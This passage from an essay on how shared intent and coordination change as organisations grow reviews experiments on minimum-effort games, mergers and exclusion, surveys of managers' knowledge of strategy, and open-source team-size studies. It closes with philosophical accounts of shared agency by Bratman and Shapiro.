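People who share a goal can fail to reach it simply because they doubt one another, like the salesman and the engineers who were each unsure that the other side took reliability seriously. Suppose the hospital firm's next release has 12 parts, each with its own engineer, and a fault in any part will bring down the rota. All 12 engineers want the release to work, and none has a bonus that depends on anything else. Thorough testing takes a week, and an engineer wastes that week if even one of the others doesn't test properly. If she trusts the other 11, she does best by testing thoroughly. If she doubts one of them, she may decide not to, and her colleagues may have the same doubts about her.

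### Seven numbers and no talking

Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, in which each player silently chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. A higher number costs the player more, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest number that anyone chooses. In the version that Weber (2006) used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player earned, in dollars,

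0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice).

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 90 cents, the maximum. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Once everyone expects the same number, whichever of the seven it is, no player gains by choosing a different one. Going higher alone costs the player more without raising the reward, and going lower alone reduces the reward by more than it saves.

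Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of those two numbers. If p is the chance that all the others choose 7, then choosing 7 earns her 0.90p − 0.30(1 − p) on average, while choosing 1 earns her a certain 0.30. Choosing 7 therefore earns more on average only if p is more than one half. In a pair, this means she needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of her partner. In a group of n, all n − 1 others have to choose 7, so if she trusts them equally and they decide independently, she needs to be more than 0.5^(1/(n−1)) sure of each. That is about 94 per cent in a group of 12 and 99.3 per cent in a group of 100.

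Weber collected results from several experiments in which groups played the game repeatedly. The table compares the trust each player would need with what had happened by the fifth round.

| Players | Trust needed in each of the others | Number of groups | Groups with a lowest choice of 7 | Groups with a lowest choice of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 27 | 18% | 37% |
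| 6 | 87% | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 91% | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 92% | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 95% | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A large group can fail even if nearly everyone in it is willing to choose 7. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of choosing too low in any round, at least one player will do so in about 10 per cent of rounds in a pair, 46 per cent in a group of 12 and 99 per cent in a group of 100. The others see the lower minimum and tend to move towards it. According to Weber, groups that had reached the worst outcome could not raise their minimum again.

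The group sizes in the table are not hard limits. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) mentions an experiment in which Danish players were more successful in groups of up to six, with mixed results in groups of nine. In the paper's own experiment, three of eight groups with eight members settled on 7 for a while. The trust a player needs also depends on the cost of effort. If each step up cost a tenth of what it could add to the reward, instead of half, a player in a group of 12 would need to be only 81 per cent sure of each of the others. The paper also reports that lower costs or higher rewards have helped groups of four, though not enough to make them fully efficient.

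### Groups that grew from two

Most large organisations were once small, so Weber tested whether a group could get used to choosing 7 while it was small and keep doing so as it grew. Each session had 12 students. In five sessions, all 12 played from the start, for 12 rounds. In another 12 sessions, each lasting 22 rounds, two students started and the rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew.

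In nine of the growing groups, the students waiting to play saw the lowest choice in every round, and everybody knew they had seen it. In the other three, they waited in another room and joined without knowing what had happened. The original pairs did well either way, reaching a minimum of 7 in 11 of the 12 sessions and 6 in the other. The next table gives the lowest choice in each session's fourth round with 12 players.

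| How the group reached 12 | Sessions | Lowest choice in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Began with 12 players | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers knew the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The group that began with 12 players and still had a minimum of 4 later fell to 1 as well. Three of the nine informed groups kept their minimum at 7 until all 12 were playing, although one of them had dropped below 7 by its fourth round at that size. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they reached 12 players, and a fourth fell to 1 soon afterwards. But these four stayed above 1 until they had at least nine players, whereas groups that started with eight or nine had fallen to 1.

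This is fairly weak statistical evidence, because players in the same session influence one another, so each session counts as only one observation. Counted this way, a difference as large as the one between the informed groups and those that began with 12 players would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. There were also only three uninformed groups. But in each of them, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so the groups' failure was not due to one nervous newcomer.

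In Weber's model of the game, each player moves from her last choice towards the group's last minimum, with some random variation because she is unsure what the others will do. This variation shrinks as the group gains experience, but a newcomer who doesn't know the history increases it for everybody, including the original pair, who know that she doesn't know they have always chosen 7. Telling a new engineer at the hospital firm privately that everyone tests thoroughly may therefore not be enough, because the other 11 also need to know that she has been told.

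Players can also learn what to expect when their group grows. In one of Weber's informed groups, the minimum seemed to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several players began to lower their choices in anticipation. Engineers who have seen standards slip after every round of hiring might start cutting corners when they hear that more hiring is planned.

### Growing too fast

Weber also describes an experiment in which one participant acted as manager and decided when to add players. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again with a smaller group, grew it more slowly and reached 12 players with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that managers might do better to add people once the group meets certain conditions than on a fixed schedule. The founder could, for example, wait to hire more engineers until the last group of recruits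 tests as thoroughly as the people who trained them.

*Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) compared fast and slow growth in a more difficult game, where a player earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do. The researchers first formed cooperative pairs and less cooperative groups of four. Each group of four then joined a pair, either all at once or one person every second round. There were 14 groups of six in each condition.

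The original pairs reacted to the growth schedule before anyone had joined them. In the three rounds after they learned it, pairs who expected four newcomers at once contributed an average of 10.0 of a possible 20 units, while those who expected them one at a time contributed 15.5. The slow-growth pairs had already been contributing a little more, but even allowing for this, announcing fast growth reduced contributions by about four units more than announcing slow growth did. Shortly after all the newcomers had arrived, members of the slow-growth groups contributed an average of 9.7 units, compared with 5.7 in the fast-growth groups.

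Contributions kept falling in both conditions, to 6.7 and 3.4 units over the last ten rounds, so slow growth seems to have delayed the decline more than it prevented it. Slow growth can also sacrifice the benefits of size. In a third condition, members voted on how many newcomers to admit. These groups kept contributions high but stopped growing too early, and earned about as little as the groups that had grown fast. Members who had joined from the less cooperative group opposed further growth most strongly.

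### How many people are new

Weber's newcomers could learn the group's history by watching a few numbers being posted on a board. Employees usually have to learn an organisation's history from colleagues over months or years, and some colleagues leave before they can teach anyone. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll use a formal model and computer simulations to study how hiring, turnover and socialisation (how newcomers take on an organisation's ways) together affect culture as organisations grow, shrink and merge.

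A much simpler invented model shows how the three might interact at the hospital firm. Suppose its eight original members understand the founder's intent fully, and recruits arrive with 20 per cent of that understanding. Each year, 15 per cent of the staff leave, and those who stay gain half of the understanding they still lack. The firm grows to 4,681 people either over 20 years, at about 38 per cent a year, or over three years, growing more than eightfold each year. The table gives the average understanding at the end of each growth period, and in a firm that has stayed the same size for 20 years.

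| Growth | Average understanding | If everyone who stays a year understands fully | If recruits arrive with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| To 4,681 people in 20 years | 56% | 69% | 72% |
| To 4,681 people in three years | 24% | 28% | 53% |

Both growing firms end up the same size, but the slower one has about three newcomers for every five people who have been there for a year or more, while the faster one has almost nine for every one. Better training after the first year hardly helps the faster firm, because so few of its staff have been there that long. It would gain more by hiring people who already think like the founder or by training recruits before they start work. High turnover can have the same effect as growth. A firm of constant size that replaced 38 per cent of its staff every year would have the same average understanding as the firm that grew over 20 years.

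The model probably makes the faster-growing firm look better than it should, because it assumes that people learn equally quickly however few experienced colleagues they have. It also assumes that only newcomers change. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, by Carroll and Harrison, describes another simulation, in which all members influence one another and the strength of each link depends on how similar the two people are. When newcomers outnumber experienced staff by nine to one, the experienced staff may adapt to them instead. None of these calculations can establish how quickly people in real firms learn.

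A firm that passes on its expectations may preserve bad ones too. If the hospital firm's engineers were used to careless testing, for example, the founder might want newcomers to know less about the past. In *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, Carrillo and Gromb present a model in which old and culturally uniform organisations are reluctant to change their culture when circumstances change. But this reluctance has a benefit, because people are more willing to put effort into learning an organisation's ways if they expect those ways to last.

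### When two groups combine

A merger brings in many newcomers at once who have already learned different expectations. *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication* (Fehr, 2011) reports an early test in which Marc Knez and Colin Camerer merged small groups that had been playing the minimum-effort game. The lowest choice prevailed in 80 per cent of the merged groups.

Fehr ran a similar experiment with 204 students, who chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. They first played in groups of three, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was 40 in 19 per cent of the groups and 0 in 35 per cent. Fehr then merged more successful groups with less successful ones and told each side the other's latest lowest effort. At first, people from the less successful groups raised their effort, and most of the others maintained or increased theirs. Without communication, however, effort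 soon declined, and most merged groups settled on a low level.

In some sessions, players could announce their planned effort before each round. The announcements were not binding, and about 31 per cent were untrue in the first round after the merger, but most of these groups still reached the best outcome. Other players had to vote on whether to pay 20 points each per round for announcements. Only 51 per cent voted in favour, although moving from the worst outcome to the best would earn each player 120 points. Support was 69 per cent among players whose last effort before the merger was below 20, and 36 per cent among those above 20. Players who had coordinated well in a group of three apparently saw little need for announcements in a group of six.

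Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, merged groups that had developed different private languages, like the departmental codes in Crémer and colleagues' model. Each laboratory "firm" had a manager and an employee, who looked at the same 16 photographs of offices. The manager described eight of them so that the employee could pick them out in the right order, and both earned more if they finished quickly. At first this took an average of 249 seconds. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers, but soon needed only the word "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor they both knew. By the twentieth round, the average had fallen to 48 seconds.

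Weber and Camerer then had one manager work with both her own employee and one from another firm. The average time rose to 130 seconds. In one session, the manager kept referring to coffee mugs in a picture that the new employee knew as "cupboard in back", and they spent nearly a minute on it. The manager's own employee also slowed down, because she had to sit through explanations she didn't need. In five other sessions, groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs, so the slowdown did not come from having an extra person.

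Before the merger, participants predicted an average of 69 seconds for the ten rounds after it. The actual average was 86, and 33 of 43 predictions were too optimistic. When the merger went badly, participants tended to blame one another's ability. Employees rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's at 4.8, although the new manager had the harder job of speaking to two people with different vocabularies.

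The merged firms recovered, however. In the last five rounds they averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 just before the merger, and used three people instead of four. Weber and Camerer calculate that, allowing for the saved wages, the merger paid off from the sixth round onwards. In a real merger, people have to agree on far more than names for 16 pictures, and they may have reasons to keep their old ways. Weber and Camerer cite research in which the profitability of acquired businesses fell after mergers, but acknowledge that such studies have not been able to isolate the effect of conflicting cultures.

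### Choosing whom to work with

Players in the standard game have to stay with their group, however badly one member behaves. Riedl and colleagues instead let players choose in each round whom to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest choice among the people she interacted with. They were also proportional to the share of the group she interacted with, so if everyone chose 7, she earned the most by interacting with everyone.

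Suppose that in a group of 24, one player chooses 1 and the rest choose 7. The other 23 each earn only 10 points if they keep interacting with the low chooser, but about 124 if they all exclude her. Once excluded, she earns nothing instead of the 70 points she would have earned if the others had kept her, and she can see what she needs to do to get back in.

Riedl and colleagues ran three groups of 24 with this choice and three without it. In the groups without it, somebody chose 1 in every round. In the groups with it, at least 98.6 per cent of players chose 7 in every round from the ninth to the second-to-last. Players often excluded one another at first, and by the third round only 59 per cent of possible pairs were interacting, but from the eleventh round on at least 97 per cent were. In groups of eight, most players excluded for a low choice responded by raising it. Three groups of each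 kind is a small sample, but the difference was very large.

Other researchers have had similar success when players could choose their groups. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their group and let groups merge. Large, efficient groups came to dominate in most of their experimental communities. Small "seed" groups seem to have established both a norm of maximum effort and trust that nobody would panic over an occasional low choice. In *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups*, Charness and Yang (2014) found very high contributions in a game with an incentive to free-ride, when members could vote to exclude someone, leave, or merge with another group.

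Large groups can therefore coordinate well if people can avoid a colleague who lets them down. But Riedl and colleagues' players could look up everything that each of the other 23 had done in earlier rounds. In a firm of 4,681, an engineer knows this about her own team at best. She usually cannot choose her colleagues either, so a manager has to notice who is working carelessly and act. Riedl and colleagues also point out that the threat of exclusion may work even where nobody sees anyone excluded. If the firm has not dismissed a careless tester in years, it may tolerate careless testing, or its engineers may test carefully because they know it would dismiss them otherwise.

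### Where firms differ from silent groups

Some work depends on the slowest or most careless contributor. In Riedl and colleagues' example, an aircraft cannot leave until the last ground crew has finished. But few tasks depend in this way on everyone in a large firm. If the hospital firm's 512 front-line teams work independently, the nine members of each need to trust only one another, and one team's failure doesn't spread to the others. Trust becomes harder as the firm grows only if more people come to depend on the same weakest contributor, as when all the engineers change one shared database.

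People in firms can also talk to each other, which helped Fehr's groups of six a great deal but may help less in larger groups. Weber notes that large groups have found the game difficult even when they could communicate, and Fehr cites an experiment in which a randomly chosen leader addressed a large group without success. The founder has advantages over a randomly chosen student, since her staff know her record and she can promote people who do as she asks.

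Applying results from a dozen students to a firm of thousands is also risky. The largest groups had 12 players in *Managing Growth* and 24 in the work of Riedl and colleagues. In an experiment modelled on bank runs, *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* found that the behaviour of small groups did not predict that of large ones when the better choice was risky enough.

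The laboratory game is easier than work in one respect, because every player knows exactly what a 7 is and sees the group's lowest choice after each round. At work, two engineers may both believe they have tested thoroughly when one has spent a day on it and the other a week, and they may not find out about the difference until the rota goes down.

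## Whether larger organisations are in fact less aligned

If scarce attention, extra layers of management and hurried hiring weaken shared intent, people in large firms should on average understand their firm's aims less well than people in small ones. Researchers could test this by asking employees of many firms what their leaders want, comparing the answers with what the leaders say, and checking whether the match gets worse with size. They have asked managers this question in hundreds of companies, but the best-known results don't compare large firms with small ones. Studies that do compare sizes have usually measured something else, such as profits or the amount of code people write.

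### What managers can name

Donald Sull of MIT and Rebecca Homkes of London Business School asked managers to list their company's top three to five priorities. Fortune (2015) reported answers from more than 11,000 senior managers in more than 400 companies, and only about a third could name the top three. Even among managers who had helped to develop the strategy, only slightly more than half could, according to London Business School's *Two thirds of senior managers can't name their firm's top priorities*.

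In *No One Knows Your Strategy* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2018), Sull and other colleagues report that in 124 organisations, 28 per cent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three of its priorities. At one technology company with more than 10,000 employees, 97 per cent of the senior leaders surveyed had said they clearly understood the priorities. When the researchers asked them to write the priorities down, a quarter could list three of the five, and a third could list none. The chief executive had communicated these priorities regularly, and they had not changed for two years.

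The company's top team had 11 members, barely more than the hospital firm in its first years. Six of them could list at least four of the five priorities, three could list only one, and two could list none. These 11 people worked together, so the company's 10,000 other employees can hardly be the only reason some of them couldn't list the priorities.

Across the organisations studied, agreement fell from 51 per cent in the top team to 22 per cent among the executives who reported to it, and more gradually after that. This does not seem to fit Williamson's model, in which every step loses the same fraction and agreement would have fallen to about 9 per cent at the next level and 4 per cent at the one after. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the first drop occurred because the direct reports were not present at the top team's discussions and tended to see the company from their own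 department. If so, growth might damage alignment most when a firm first adds managers who are not in the founder's meetings, which could happen well before it has a thousand employees.

But comparing people at different levels of one company doesn't show how companies of different sizes compare. A comparison by size would also need a different way of scoring the answers. Respondents could list up to five priorities and passed if they got any three right, so managers at a company with only three priorities had to know all of them. Suppose a manager has an even chance of knowing each priority. She would pass 12.5 per cent of the time if the company has three priorities and 50 per cent of the time if it has five. If large companies tend to have more priorities, this scoring would make them look better aligned than they are.

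When the survey covered 7,600 managers in 262 companies, the researchers had deliberately picked complex companies in volatile industries. This sample can show that poor agreement is common in such companies, but it provides little evidence about whether managers agreed more when those companies were smaller.

Of the survey's 69 items, the best predictor of alignment was whether managers consistently explained why their team's goals mattered to both the team and the company. This is only a correlation, and managers who know the strategy will find it easier to explain why goals matter. Still, it suggests that companies differ in ways that headcount does not measure.

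Naming priorities is also an imperfect test of shared intent. An engineer at the hospital firm might write "reliability" and still block the urgent security patch, while a colleague who forgot the official wording might decide as the founder would have. Shattuck's test, in which company commanders had to respond to an unexpected situation, came closer to measuring shared intent, but it included only four battalions.

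### Layers and profits in large manufacturers

Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, studied how size was related to internal problems in 784 listed American manufacturers with sales of more than $500 million, mostly using data from 1998. Williamson had argued in 1975 that four problems limit the size of firms. None of them appears in company accounts, so Canbäck used substitute measures.

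| Problem | What Canbäck measured | Firms with data |
|---|---|---|
| Less commitment as work becomes more specialised | Labour cost per employee | 146 |
| Senior managers out of touch | Age of the company | 638 |
| | Years its officers had worked there | 163 |
| Limits on rewarding individual results | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 |
| Distortion of messages between layers | Number of hierarchical levels | 386 |

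Canbäck concluded that these problems increase with size and harm performance, while economies of scale improve it. He called the result inconclusive for the problem closest to shared intent. Companies with more levels grew slightly faster and were slightly less profitable, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. His evidence for the other three problems is also weaker than his summary suggests. He estimated eight links between the four problems and either growth or profitability, and only two were more than twice their standard error. In those two, companies whose managers seemed out of touch grew more slowly, and companies with weak individual incentives were less profitable.

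A second analysis of the same 784 firms seems to contradict the first. In *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price reported strong support for the claim that distorted communication harms performance. But they had combined the four problems into one underlying factor and estimated its effect. That factor accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how out of touch managers seemed, and only about 16 per cent of the variation in the number of levels. The researchers used the company's age and its officers' tenure to infer how out of touch managers were, so the combined result may mostly show that old companies with long-serving officers grow slowly. That might be because their markets have stopped growing.

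Even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence about shared intent. Extra levels may distort messages, but a company with ten levels may still pass them on more accurately than a company with five. Profits depend on prices, competitors and luck as well as on whether employees understand the strategy, so a large firm that sells enough can be profitable despite a good deal of misunderstanding. In the invented example of Williamson's model, the five-layer firm earned 68 times as much as the two-layer firm, although much less of the founder's intention reached its front line.

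The smallest firms in the sample were also large by most standards. Comparing a manufacturer that has $500 million in sales with one that has $50 billion cannot show what happened when either grew from eight people to 800.

### Bigger firms with better management

Research on management practices is more favourable to large organisations. In the World Management Survey, interviewers ask plant managers open questions about 18 practices, such as how they track production, set targets and deal with poor performers. They score each practice from 1 to 5 without telling the managers. One particularly relevant practice is whether the company's goals are reflected in targets further down. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in 2010 and reported that better-managed firms tended to be larger as well as more productive.

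The higher scores of large firms do not mean that their staff understand one another better. The eight people at the hospital firm would probably have scored badly, since they had no written targets or formal reviews, but they settled the shift-swapping problem before lunch. At 4,681 people, the firm would need such practices just to replace some of what its staff used to learn by talking in one room. The survey also relies on what managers say about targets, so it cannot establish whether an engineer three levels down knows what her target is for.

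Good management may also cause firms to grow, since well-run firms win customers and hire more people, while badly run ones stay small or close. The correlation between size and good management still counts against the view that growth simply makes organisations worse. Large firms may have more coordination problems than small ones but also be better at dealing with them, in which case a single measure of "alignment" could show them to be either more or less aligned.

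### Do larger software teams produce less?

Open-source software offers much more detailed data, because its developers, many of them volunteers, store their code in public repositories that record who changed what and when. Two research groups, both with members at ETH Zurich, used these records to study how output changes with team size and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between five and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and related the output R in each window to the number c of developers active in it:

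R ∝ c^β.

If β is 1, output is proportional to the number of developers. The average estimate of β was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5, and each developer produced about 26 per cent more.

In 2016, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that productivity fell as teams grew. They measured output over seven days but counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member.

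Both groups could be right if, for example, a project attracts many more contributors in its second year but only a few of them are active in any one week.

| Week | Active this week | Contributors in the past 295 days | Edits | Edits per active person | Edits per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, quiet | 4 | 40 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, busy | 8 | 40 | 30 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Year 2, quiet | 8 | 160 | 30 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
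| Year 2, busy | 16 | 160 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.47 |

Whenever the number of active people doubles, edits rise 2.5 times, as Sornette and colleagues found. But between the two years, the number of contributors quadrupled while average weekly edits rose only 2.5 times, so edits per contributor fell by more than a third, in line with Scholtes and colleagues. The first calculation compares busy and quiet weeks. A coming release may bring out more people and also make each of them work harder, even if the presence of others doesn't improve anyone's work. The second calculation is closer to what people mean by growth, but it counts a volunteer who fixed one spelling mistake in March as a member of the team in November. Scholtes and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without people who had contributed only once.

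Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, attributed the disagreement largely to the choice of projects, since 134 of their group's 164 projects had fewer than 50 contributors, while the other group had picked only projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to both sets of projects.

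| Method | Projects chosen by | Projects where output grew faster than team size |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 29 of 159 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 0 of 58 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects. Gut and Goldman also found that each method was biased towards its own group's conclusion. They could reproduce the 2014 results only by leaving out every period in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, which removes many periods with a weak link and so raises the average. The 2016 method included each project's first days, when a few people may upload code that they wrote before the project became public.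 This makes those few people look extraordinarily productive, and later, larger teams look worse by comparison.

The results moved closer together without the first filter and with each project's first 330 days left out of the second method. Across both sets of projects, output still grew faster than team size in about 85 per cent of cases under Sornette and colleagues' method and about 37 per cent under the other. Gut and Goldman did not test how much of the remaining gap comes from the different windows for counting team members, although the invented project suggests it could be a lot.

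### Why output is a poor guide to shared intent

Scholtes's group later addressed several of these problems in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022). They selected 201 projects so that team sizes from two to 1,711 were well represented, and dropped unusually large and small edits to exclude most code imports. They measured team size and output over the same 42-week windows. With two measures of collaboration held constant, doubling a team was associated with 22 to 30 per cent less output per member. Total output would still rise by 40 to 56 per cent, so a project could have good reasons to accept more people.

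This is probably the best evidence here that larger teams produce less per member, but it does not show that their members understand one another less. Team size alone explained less than 15 per cent of the differences in productivity. Adding two measures of collaboration, the number of colleagues whose code a developer edited and the share of her edits that changed other people's code, raised this to almost half. Developers were less productive when they made more of their edits to other people's code, perhaps because they first had to work out what its author had meant. That would be a loss of shared context, but other people's code may also contain the harder problems.

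Holding these measures constant makes it harder to tell how size affects output. In some projects, growth may slow developers down by making them edit more code written by strangers, and the calculation would then remove a real effect of growth. In others, the difficulty of the project may both attract more people and require more editing of old code, and leaving the measure out would then wrongly attribute the effects of that difficulty to size.

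According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), Scholtes and colleagues suggested that growing coordination overhead helped to explain the fall in productivity. They used the density of the network of people who edited one another's code as a stand-in for that overhead. But two developers may edit each other's code because they are working closely together or because each keeps undoing the other's work.

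High output isn't reliable evidence of good coordination either. Sornette and colleagues offer one possible explanation for their result that doesn't require developers to help one another. A few people contribute far more than the rest, and a larger group of active developers is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers who contribute more than r falls in proportion to 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, this alone makes total output grow as the number of active developers to the power β, where β = 1/μ. For the Apache web server, μ was about 0.92, which implies a β of about 1.1, but the measured β was about 1.5. Something else would have to explain the difference, such as one person's change prompting a colleague to fix or extend it.

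Repositories also don't record whether the work was worth doing. If two teams at the hospital firm spent a year unknowingly building the same feature, all these measures would show twice the output.

The results for paid software development are less dramatic. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues, who used industry data that measured the functions a program provides instead of edits to its code. In most cases they could not confirm that scale brought either gains or losses, although they had to discard more than half the data because its quality was poor.

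The tools researchers use to read repositories add further uncertainty. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential repository studies with four tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but in the third, the results differed enough between tools to change the conclusion. These differences arose partly from small technical decisions that the tools' users might never notice.

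### The same company, spread out

Large organisations are often spread over many places, so a comparison by headcount may partly measure the effect of distance. The pandemic allowed researchers to study distance while the size of a company changed little. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Longqi Yang, David Holtz and colleagues (2022), analysed the e-mails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some of them had already worked remotely before the pandemic, so it disrupted their lives without moving them out of an office. Comparing them with employees who had switched to remote work helped the researchers separate the effect of remote work from the other effects of the pandemic.

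One study estimated that company-wide remote work reduced the share of collaboration time people spent with contacts in other groups by about a quarter. Groups became more closely connected internally but had fewer links to one another. People also relied less on conversation and more on messages they could answer later.

Distance can therefore reduce contact between departments even if nobody joins the company. But Yang and colleagues measured communication, not understanding, and their study covered only the first few months of an unusual year. People who spoke less often to other departments may have remembered what they had learned earlier, or made better use of the conversations they still had.

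### Firms that did not last

Any comparison of existing organisations leaves out the ones that failed, which can hide a loss of alignment caused by growth. Suppose 100 firms have 80 people each. In half of them, 80 per cent of the staff understand the founder's intent, and in the other half 40 per cent do, so the average is 60 per cent. All of them try to grow, and growth lowers the share in each firm by 15 percentage points. Forty of the poorly aligned firms and ten of the well-aligned ones fail before they become large. The 50 that remain have an average of 57 per cent. A researcher who compared them with new firms of 80 people would find a difference of three points, even though growth had lowered the share in each firm by 15.

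The bias can also make large firms look worse even if growth does no harm, because a small firm whose people misunderstand one another may soon run out of money, while a large one with a famous product can survive for years. Similarly, the two open-source samples can't show much about projects that failed as they grew. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed top performers from a much larger set of projects, and the opposing study, summarised in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), drew its 58 projects from the 100 that other developers had copied most often.

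Age and complexity cause similar difficulties. Large firms tend to be older, and an older firm may have more outdated rules but also more people who remember why they exist. Large firms also tend to sell more products in more countries, so their employees have more to understand. A researcher can compare firms of the same age with the same number of products, but adding products may be either a cause or a result of a firm's growth.

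### How to test the effect of growth

A better study would follow the same firms before and after they grew, with the order in which they grew chosen at random. Suppose 60 software firms of about 80 people each plan to double in size. Researchers randomly choose 30 to hire now, while the others wait 18 months. All 60 keep the same offices, products and bonuses, so that the effects of changing these aren't mistaken for effects of headcount.

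Before hiring anyone, each founder privately decides what she would want done in ten situations that the firm has never faced, such as a customer demanding a risky feature by the end of the month. Employees then guess which of four options the founder chose, first with only the facts they already have and then with all the facts she considered. The researchers also ask what each employee would do herself. The answers help to separate ignorance, different interpretations and different preferences. People from other firms answer the same questions to provide a baseline. If 40 per cent of them can guess the founder's choice, a score of 45 per cent among employees shows very little shared intent.

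The researchers would repeat the test with new situations after six and 18 months and report the original staff's results separately from the newcomers'. If only the newcomers scored badly and they caught up by 18 months, the problem would be the speed of hiring. If the original staff also got worse and stayed worse after hiring had stopped, size would be a more likely cause. To help separate the effect of management layers from that of headcount, half of the growing firms could give existing managers more direct reports while the other half added a layer. The researchers would have to keep firms that closed or were sold in the results, for instance by testing their staff shortly before they closed.

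Even this study would miss small effects. If firms' scores typically changed by about ten percentage points for unrelated reasons, 30 firms in each group could reveal a growth effect of at least about seven points with reasonable confidence. The comparison between wider spans and an extra layer, with 15 firms on each side, could detect only a difference of at least about ten points. Testing thousands of employees in a single firm would not solve this, because the researchers would still have observed only one firm growing.

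Few founders would let a researcher decide when they can hire, so a more practical version could use a government programme that gives hiring grants to firms above a certain score. It would compare firms that narrowly qualified with firms that narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar at the start, although the successful firms would also gain money and perhaps confidence. The founder would learn more from either version about growing from 80 people to 160 than about growing to 4,681.

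## How large organisations act together without sharing everything

Large organisations still get a great deal done, even if growth weakens shared intent. The hospital firm's software would still publish rotas every night if half of its 4,681 people forgot why the founder puts reliability first. So she may not need everyone to share her intent, or at least not all the time.

### Painters who do not care about the house

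Philosophers disagree about how much people must have in common before they count as acting together. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions that are enough for two people to share an intention, such as the intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both make the trip. Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other person into the car. Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other on the way. Each will keep to the plan only if the other does. Both can tell that these conditions hold.

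The eight people who settled the shift-swapping request before lunch come close to this description. Bratman does not require them to have the same reasons, so people can have a shared intention in his sense without the "why" of shared intent. He also had small groups in mind. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) included a duet but left out an orchestra, because a conductor has authority over the players.

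Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argued that these conditions are too demanding for large groups. In his main example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is leaving, and Baker replies that he doesn't care, since he will be paid anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. But if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, Shapiro thinks they will have painted it together.

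Shapiro's second argument is that Bratman's defence of shared intention stops working as a group grows. The philosopher David Velleman had asked how anyone can intend that "we" will do something when it is partly up to somebody else. Bratman answered that each person can be confident of the other, because each knows that the other's intention depends on her own. But if any two of three friends are enough to throw a party, none of them is essential. At Microsoft, most employees have never heard of one another, so one person's intention can hardly depend on another's.

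Shapiro replaced the shared intention with a shared plan. Somebody designs a plan at least partly for the group, and most members accept it, which means they will do their own parts and let others do theirs. They don't need to know the whole plan, as long as they can find out the parts that affect them. They must also settle conflicts peacefully and openly. An engineer at the hospital firm can meet these conditions while caring only about her salary.

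Shapiro and Bratman disagree less than this suggests. According to a review of the essay collection *Rational and Social Agency*, Shapiro was criticising Bratman's early work, which treated the conditions as necessary, and Bratman now claims only that they are sufficient. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of joint action, writes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that her own account applies to large groups without difficulty. Shapiro objects that she too expects more commitment than Baker and Charlie have.

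### When the plan runs out

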